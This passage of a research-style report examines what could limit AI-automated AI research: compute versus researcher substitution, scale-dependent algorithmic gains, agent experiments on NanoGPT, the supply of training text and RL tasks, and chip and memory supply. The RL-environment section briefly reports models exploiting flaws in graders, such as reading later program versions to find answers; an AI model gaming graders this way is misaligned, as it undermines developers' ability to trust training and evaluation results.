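They describe the results as similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether it is above or below 1.

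Much of the underlying data is also guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this in the main results, the standard errors grow to 0.66 and 0.42, which gives 95 per cent intervals of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. These intervals still lie on opposite sides of 1, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model and would probably remain with more precise data of the same kind.

Whitfill and Wu see one point in favour of the experiments version. The compute version's estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero when they took training compute into account, and it should not have changed if that version were correct. However, they had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. Because their measure of research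 compute is therefore training compute divided by three, including training compute could have shifted the estimate even if the compute version were right.

The same shortcut assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. With training compute held fixed, only the number of staff can vary, so the near-zero estimate shows only that companies did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

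Even perfect records from these years couldn't show how much compute researchers would need if they worked a hundred times faster. People did nearly all the thinking, and companies could hire more of them but could not speed them up that much.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Suppose a company has a third as much compute for research as for training its largest model. It could not run even one full-size experiment, but it could run 333 tests at a thousandth of the size. Now suppose its next model takes ten times as much compute to train and its research compute stays the same. If tests of the old size still predict what will work, the company can still run 333 of them. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the model, it can run only 33, and hiring more researchers would not increase that number.

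This also affects Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's experiments version, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments, because the company uses those algorithms to build a more capable frontier model, and tests relevant to that model need as much compute as before. A company with a fixed set of chips could instead keep the same target model and train it with less and less compute, which would reduce the compute needed for tests and let it run more AI researchers. Those researchers would not be more capable, though, unless the company eventually used the freed compute to train a better model.

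Past breakthroughs suggest that small tests can miss a lot. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed earlier research and ran some small tests of its own. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that developers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions.

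### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which leaves about nine times as much for everything else, including experiments. Whitfill and Wu, by contrast, assume that research used a third as much compute as training. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training, since a company may count a run as training even if it never leads to a released model. Whitfill and Wu's estimates would not change if their ratio was wrong by the same factor in every year, but they would if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade.

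Epoch's estimate also implies that a company could gain little by moving compute from final training runs to other research. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had about 11 per cent more compute for its other research.

AI systems that do research need some of the same chips that experiments need. Models in which AI labour grows without taking compute from experiments leave out this competition. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold, but that figure alone doesn't show how serious the competition is. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly affect experiments, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would take up half of the compute.

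These figures show how companies use their compute, but not what they would gain from having more. A company might devote much of its compute to experiments because they are essential, or because researchers with plenty of chips use them carelessly.

### How much algorithmic progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied which past improvements would have helped a developer whose compute stayed the same. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

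They began with a modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced individual components with older ones:

- the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range;
- the positional encoding, which tells the network the order of the words;
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training;
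- the optimiser, the rule for calculating those adjustments.

None of the newer components cut the compute needed by more than half, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network common before Transformers appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured only a 7.9-fold gain.

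#### Gains that grow with compute

The team then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). A Transformer with the older components improved with extra compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so those components save about the same proportion at any scale. LSTMs improved more slowly. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves have this form:

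error above the minimum = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a typical training budget for 2023, about 10^22 operations. They also calculated the benefit of switching from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, two guidelines for dividing compute between larger models and more data. Kaplan scaling, the earlier guideline, favoured larger models too strongly, and Chinchilla scaling corrected this.

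| Source of improvement up to 2023 | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements assumed to help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two sources grow with compute, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period may have been only about twentyfold. Moore's law implies a larger gain from hardware, about 32-fold in a decade.

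These results suggest that a shortage of training compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose advantage appears only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments.

#### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than any the team used for training, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The figure for balancing model size and data assumes that developers followed the older guidance, but whether they did is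 often unknown.

Other gaps could make scale more important than it appears in the table. The last row includes a twofold gain, taken from earlier research, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated this gain at 7 and 20 times and found that it grows with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a major source of recent progress, works poorly below a certain scale, but it found no conclusive evidence for this.

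Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments don't show whether gains from better data would have needed more compute. This could matter because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

#### Progress without new algorithms

Scale-dependent methods also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that invents nothing new but trains ever larger Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Its algorithms appear to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

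Many growth models treat the measured rise in algorithmic efficiency as the result of research. If part of it came from using existing methods at larger scale, those models overstate how much researchers would achieve with fixed compute. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that slower growth would have come from one invention, the Transformer.

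### When better algorithms stop helping

The extreme formula that Cunningham and colleagues use in their work on recursive self-improvement shows how past data could mislead. With C for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute, it is:

C = min(A, T) × T

| Training compute, T | Algorithmic efficiency, A | Capability, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
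| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose that compute and algorithms have always improved together, as in the first two rows. Capability quadruples when both double, and an observer might reasonably credit algorithms with half of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude. But if compute stays at 10, even a hundredfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing. Once compute rises to 20, those better algorithms start to raise capability.

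Real algorithms are less extreme, and the Transformer beat the LSTM even in very small models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers could also look for methods that suit a fixed scale. Nobody has tested how much they would find, because compute has grown throughout the history of language models.

Forethought adds that growing compute may make new groups of algorithms worthwhile, which researchers then gradually explore. This could make a software explosion less likely, because past progress on a fixed set of chips would have been slower than the historical trend suggests. But it could also make one more likely. If AI took over research after training runs had grown to, say, 10^32 operations, it might find many useful methods that were out of reach at 10^27. Larger experiments also make good methods easier to recognise. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer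 would clearly outperform an LSTM.

### An experiment with plenty of compute

In METR's NanoGPT experiment, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress then levelled off. In a public contest called the speedrun, contributors try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

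METR (2026) proposes measuring how useful an AI agent is on such a problem by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget.

To estimate the human labour involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and reduced training time by 9.8 per cent in total. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution, then corrected its estimates using the interviews. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

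METR tested six AI models in runs that cost up to $10,000 and lasted up to five days. Each agent had 32 chips available at all times. Because training speed varies randomly between runs, METR repeated the runs to check the improvements that agents claimed. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while two older models found no real improvement. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, but they depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1 per cent improvement by humans is assumed to cost $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it is assumed to cost $10,000.

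The agents did not stall for lack of chips. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so an agent that spent $10,000 used about $7,000 to $9,000 on computing. Each of the two human contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all of their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR thinks the agents ran many experiments inefficiently because they always had chips available. Cheaper experiments would probably not have increased the agents' largest improvement.

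METR did not compare agents that differed only in how much compute they had, so the study can't show how much a capable researcher would lose by having fewer chips. NanoGPT is also unusually quick to test, since a complete training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a new method works in a frontier model.

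Progress in the contest also speeds up further research, because faster training means faster tests. This may help explain why each 1 per cent improvement took about the same amount of human work as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, that steady amount of work would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Contributors said that their tools and intuition were getting better while good ideas were becoming scarcer.

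METR's results cover agents working alone. People and AI might do much better together, and METR would like to see an experiment that compares human researchers with and without AI assistance.

### Low-hanging fruit

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent can beat a person on a small budget and lose on a large one. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is:

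λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples per dollar. Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do. Agents working alone will always leave at least 60 per cent on the tree. At the budget where people alone and agents alone do equally well, each group would leave about 60 per cent. If that budget doubled, people would leave about 36 per cent but agents would still leave about 60 per cent, so two agents would achieve less than two people even though one agent had matched one person.

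A company gets the most from its money by using agents first and switching to people when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on people. In this example, it should switch when agents have picked five-sixths of the low apples, or a third of all the apples on the tree. Using people to pick the same number would have cost more than twice as much.

Each new generation of agents would thus bring a burst of progress that fades once the agents have found the improvements within their reach, whereas most growth models predict a lasting increase in speed. The bursts might blend into a smooth trend, because developers release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents. The loop would sustain itself without people if each doubling of the agents' time horizon let them make improvements that more than doubled it again.

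Cunningham and Shetty collect examples that fit this picture. In one, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking research. From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could make improvements equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work before they stalled.

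Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model treats progress as purely a matter of thinking, without accounting for the compute that experiments need. An agent's progress can level off because it lacks ability or because it lacks chips, and a plateau alone doesn't show which. METR's agents had plenty of chips, which suggests that they lacked ability. A company with much better AI researchers could still run short of chips.

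### Experiments that would vary compute

The most direct test would be to change how much compute researchers have and measure how their progress changes. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity with randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments on the question in 2025. In a simple experiment, a company would randomly assign similar research teams to different compute budgets and compare the improvements they found.

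Such a trial would not need a huge supply of AI labour. If research effort depends on compute and labour as in the formula used earlier, with equal weights, cutting compute to a hundredth creates the same ratio of labour to compute as multiplying labour by 100. The size of the cut matters, however:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research effort left with half the compute | With a hundredth of the compute |
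|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 67% | 2% |
| 5/6 | 70% | 6% |
| 1 | 71% | 10% |

We would learn almost nothing from halving teams' compute, because progress varies between teams by much more than the few percentage points the experiment would need to detect. A hundredfold cut would show much more clearly how far research depends on compute, but companies might be reluctant to slow their own researchers that much. They could run the trial at less cost on a small problem such as NanoGPT, but the results might not apply to frontier models.

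A short trial could also make compute look more essential than it is. Researchers used to plentiful chips would need time to learn to work with fewer, and methods suited to scarce compute might take years to develop.

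## Measurements of the supply of training data

Most studies of how compute and labour combine in AI research leave out data, although larger models generally need more text to learn from. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general text, grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3 per cent.

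### How much text a model needs

The Chinchilla guideline for dividing compute between model size and data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about 0.8 words. The results fit this equation:

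L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can only train a larger model by using fewer tokens.

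Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute. A hundred times as much compute is therefore best used with about ten times as much text.

| Training compute (operations) | Best model size (parameters) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 3.43 × 10^25 | 520 billion | 11 trillion |
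| 1.27 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 1.30 × 10^28 | 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion |

Under the older Kaplan guideline, a hundredfold increase in compute required only about 3.5 times as much text, so a shortage of data seemed distant. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own guideline by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher, which was four times the size and had used about the same compute but far less text, scored 60 per cent.

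The equation also shows what happens if text runs out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter because α and β are almost equal, at about 0.35. When they are equal, limited model size and limited data each cause half of the avoidable error in a model trained at the best ratio. Without more text, even an infinitely large model would therefore remove only half of that error. With unlimited text, a developer could halve both parts by making the model and the dataset about seven times as large, which takes about 50 times the compute. At fourfold growth a year, companies reach that amount in under three years. Spending the same compute on a larger model without adding text would remove only about 37 per cent of the avoidable error. Another 50-fold increase would raise this to about 47 per cent, compared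 with 75 per cent if text were unlimited. More chips would still improve pre-training, but by less and less, unless developers found better ways to use the same text.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rough guide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the study, cites evidence that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the data are of higher quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often go far above 20 because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, uses up text sooner.

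### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the demand for text with the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and later updated their estimates to 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, or about 440 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

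The estimate of the stock of web text includes two adjustments, which nearly cancel out. Only 10 to 40 per cent of the text is good enough to train on, but training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 contained about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. By the formula for finite stocks given earlier, they would reach the estimated stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The full simulation, which also allows for slower growth in compute, gives a median date of 2028 for reaching that limit, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training runs would by then use about 5 × 10^28 operations. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, they would reach the limit about a year sooner. The highest estimate of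 the stock is 16 times the lowest, but the dates they imply are only about three years apart.

October 2026 is already within the forecast range. On the trend that Villalobos and colleagues describe, the largest training sets would now contain about 60 trillion tokens, a seventh of the effective stock, and would match the full stock in little more than two years. This is hard to check because developers don't always publish the size of their training sets, and Villalobos and colleagues could not find it even for GPT-4. The estimate still influences research. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* as a reason to prepare for scarce text. In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues named data and energy as bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030, though they considered steady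 or much faster progress plausible too.

Other sources of human data would help only a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, most of them private. Using them all would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of them. They estimate that the web's images and videos are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens of text, which they consider too little to prevent a bottleneck. Paying people to write more would cost too much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

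### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in 2023. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) restates their scaling law, in which each further pass over the same text is worth less than the one before. If a developer has U tokens and trains on them n times, the value in fresh tokens is:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/R*))]

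R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Villalobos and colleagues report that, according to Muennighoff's team, repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times as much. At the top of that range, R* is 14, so four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes about 10 times. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the maximum to 5 times because approaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes.

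Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. After enough repetition the models began to overfit, memorising the training text and predicting new text less well. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

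Kim and colleagues remedied this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping a model's parameters small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew, though by less and less. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, which lowered the loss further. They estimate that the usual approach, which already repeats its data, would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best recipe. If demand for text grew 2.4-fold a year, this gain would postpone a shortage by just under two years.

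Xu and colleagues also trained their models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which made memorising harder. This had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text, an increase equal to roughly four months of growth in demand. They also found that a shortage of data harms larger models more, whereas in the equation from Hoffmann and colleagues it harms models of every size equally. Adding parameters to make up for missing text may therefore work less well than the older equation implies.

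| Study | Model size (parameters) | Different tokens available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million in the main tests | Best recipe worth 5.17 times as much text |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million | Hiding tokens worth 1.3 times as much text |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 153 million to 1.5 billion | 333 million to 3 billion | Best result can take too long to reach |

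These experiments used tiny amounts of text. The effective stock of public text is two million times as large as the dataset in Kim's main tests, and the only evidence that the gains would persist at that scale is extrapolation.

The methods also depend on plentiful compute. Kim's largest models had 140 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla guideline recommends, and they trained on the text eight times. Training on the whole stock of public text in the same way would take about 1,100 times the compute of an ordinary run on it, or more than 10^31 operations. A smaller model could achieve part of the gain with less compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that time can also be a limit, because the best results can require so many sequential training steps that the run would miss any practical deadline.

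### Text written by AI

AI could write far more text than people do. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. AI could therefore supply enough text for training, but a model trained on its own output may learn nothing new.

The evidence on training models with synthetic data is mixed. When each generation of models learned from the text of the last, the output became more uniform and less realistic, and repeated rounds of training brought smaller gains or even losses. Mixing in human text reduced these problems. Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check the answers. For example, AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely from computer-generated problems and solutions.

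Kim's team trained a model with 300 million parameters to imitate another of the same design, and the imitator predicted new text better than the original. A model's output can therefore help extract more from a small dataset of ordinary text. The gain may be limited, because all the information about the world still comes from the same 200 million tokens.

### How much past progress came from data

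Growth models usually count any progress that compute can't explain as better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of this progress came from better data. He compares Llama 2 with the later and much stronger Qwen3, which has almost the same design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, similar to the tests developers use to compare models. Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

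*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a very similar experiment. It combined a typical public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 with a typical public dataset for each year, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 training operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

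If the gains from better data and better recipes were independent, together they would make training about 44 times as efficient. Updating both at once made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, or about 15 times over six years. The two gains therefore seem to overlap somewhat, although the write-up describes them as mostly independent.

Small experiments may also exaggerate the importance of data. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless material, so careful data selection helps it more than a large one. Much research on model design aimed to make huge training runs possible, and that benefit can't appear in a small run. Gundlach's experiments also suggest that the largest gains from new designs appear only in large training runs.

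*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed results from over 200 language models on standard collections of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite the paper's finding that the compute needed for a given performance fell by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, and attribute this partly to more efficient use of data. If so, better algorithms would reduce the need for text instead of depending on ever better supplies of it.

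Both accounts can be partly right because they rely on different tests. Training on exam questions raises a model's benchmark scores but does little to improve how well it predicts a standard collection of text. The terminology is also confusing, because Epoch AI counts better data as part of algorithmic progress, a name it admits is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

The effect on the data shortage depends on how much of the 2.5-fold gain saves data. If all of it did, the gain would slightly exceed the 2.4-fold growth in demand, and the shortage might never arrive. If the savings were split equally between model size and text, the need for text would fall by only about 1.6-fold a year, which would offset roughly half the growth in demand and delay the shortage by several years. If Millidge is right, some of the measured gain came from selecting better text, which becomes harder as the best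 text is used up. Most of the datasets in the experiment on Patel's website were selected from the same web crawl.

Even so, a software explosion would not necessarily stall. In a comment included in the experiment's write-up, Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error, much as people have done. Automated researchers could choose text faster than people do, but only from the same stock.

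### From text to tasks

Developers now depend less on collecting text. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training. One such technique is reinforcement learning, for which developers need tasks that a model can attempt many times. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They explain that a task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. The task takes place in an environment, which determines the actions the model can take and their effects. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the task is to summarise revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a correct table. Another might contain a computer program with a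 bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model fixed it.

Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, as do older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. AI laboratories also build their own, and software companies sometimes help make environments based on their products.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
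| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

A laboratory can spread these costs over several models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that laboratories reuse such copies for later models. Records of earlier attempts also become training data.

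Money isn't the tightest limit. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. A billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the usual prices. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a laboratory spends $2,400 on compute for each task, assuming five training runs with 64 attempts each at $7.50 per attempt. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories pay more for them, but its argument is reasonable because a faulty $200 task would also waste the $2,400 of compute spent training on it.

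The people interviewed were more worried about quality. They said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is hard to manage large numbers of them, check their work and make sure they aren't handing in AI output. Models also exploit flaws in graders. In one kind of coding task, a model could find the answer by looking at later versions of the program. Removing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

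### Whether the supply grows with capability

Unlike the stock of old web pages, the supply of training tasks can keep growing, and better AI could make it grow faster. AI can already write code for new environments, and its successful attempts at tasks provide examples for training the next model. A better model can also learn from some existing tasks that were once too hard. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and the people interviewed wanted it to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

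But the same progress also uses up tasks. One researcher suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. A laboratory therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as well as more of them, and harder tasks usually take people longer to write and check.

AI was not yet good at building environments without help when Barber and Denain did their interviews. One laboratory researcher complained that developers often let AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, and checking may then become the main limit. Suppose a good task takes ten hours of expert work, including two hours of checking. If AI did everything except the checking, the same experts could produce at most five times as many tasks, however fast the AI worked.

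How far AI can take over the checking depends on the subject. A computer can verify a mathematical answer or run a program's tests in seconds. But a program can pass every test and still be badly designed, and it may take months to tell whether a business plan is good. The supply of data can grow with compute and capability where computers can do the checking, but elsewhere it still depends on people or on waiting for results. Millidge suspects that covering every skill with expert-written examples would be extremely slow and expensive, and the need for so many examples made him expect advanced AI somewhat later.

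AI could also learn from ordinary work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product. When workers do a task, they produce data that make machines better at it, so machines take over more of the work, and production generates still more data. Data from one task can also improve machines at similar tasks, so automation spreads.

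With a fixed amount of machinery and computing power, this loop can start quickly but always slows down. The share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t and reached 10 per cent in year 10, it would not reach 1 per cent until year 100. People keep the remaining tasks because machines have too little data to do them cheaply. When links between tasks are uneven, a few data-rich industries can automate rapidly, while automation in the rest of the economy is delayed until useful data reaches it.

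In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when the economy can build more machines out of its growing output, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. This result depends on data never losing their value and accumulating automatically as people and machines work. But recordings of office work don't come with a reliable grade, and someone has to turn them into usable examples or tasks. Companies that make AI products may have an advantage in doing this. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which can build training tasks from the way customers use its programming tool. Programming data are also unusually easy to check because code can be tested automatically.

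## Observations of chip and memory supply

Larger datasets and repeated attempts at training tasks require more computing power, which depends on a few manufacturers. Most of them publish quarterly results, so outsiders can follow the supply of chips more closely than the supply of training data. Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024. Memory became the scarcest in 2025, and the most advanced logic chips also became scarce in 2026.

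### From order to working server

An AI chip has three main components. The logic die does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it holds the data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The table combines timing estimates from Epoch AI with the suppliers named in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

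| Component or step | Suppliers | Time before the finished chip ships |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production; Samsung and Intel compete with it | about 16 weeks |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | at least 8 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC; ASE, Amkor and Intel are alternatives | about 8 weeks |

Server makers then combine the finished chips with ordinary processors and memory (DRAM). According to Fortune (2026), an AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one. HBM is also made of stacked DRAM chips, so a shortage of DRAM production affects both the AI chip and the server around it.

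The times in the table apply to a company that already has a place on the production line. If all the lines are full, a company without a place has to outbid another customer or wait for a new factory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to the industry website SemiWiki. Adding capacity therefore takes roughly ten times as long as making a chip, or longer. TSMC now discusses future needs with its customers at least two to three years in advance.

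### Growth in computing power and spending

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By January 2026 it was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

The stock of AI computing power probably grew a little more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. Tripling required adding twice the stock that existed at the start of 2025, so the amount added in 2024 was 2/2.7, or 0.74, times that stock. If few chips were retired, the stock therefore grew almost fourfold in 2024. If new installations keep growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate. This slowdown doesn't by itself show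 that supply has reached a limit, because a small stock can easily grow quickly at first.

Most of the growth in new computing power came from buying more components. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, about 2.4 times as much. New computing power grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar spent on components bought about 14 per cent more computing power than the year before. The comparison is rough, because companies buy components months before they install the chips.

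Cloud companies pay for most of this hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, covers a wider group of cloud companies. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027. SK hynix expects growth of over 60 per cent in 2027.

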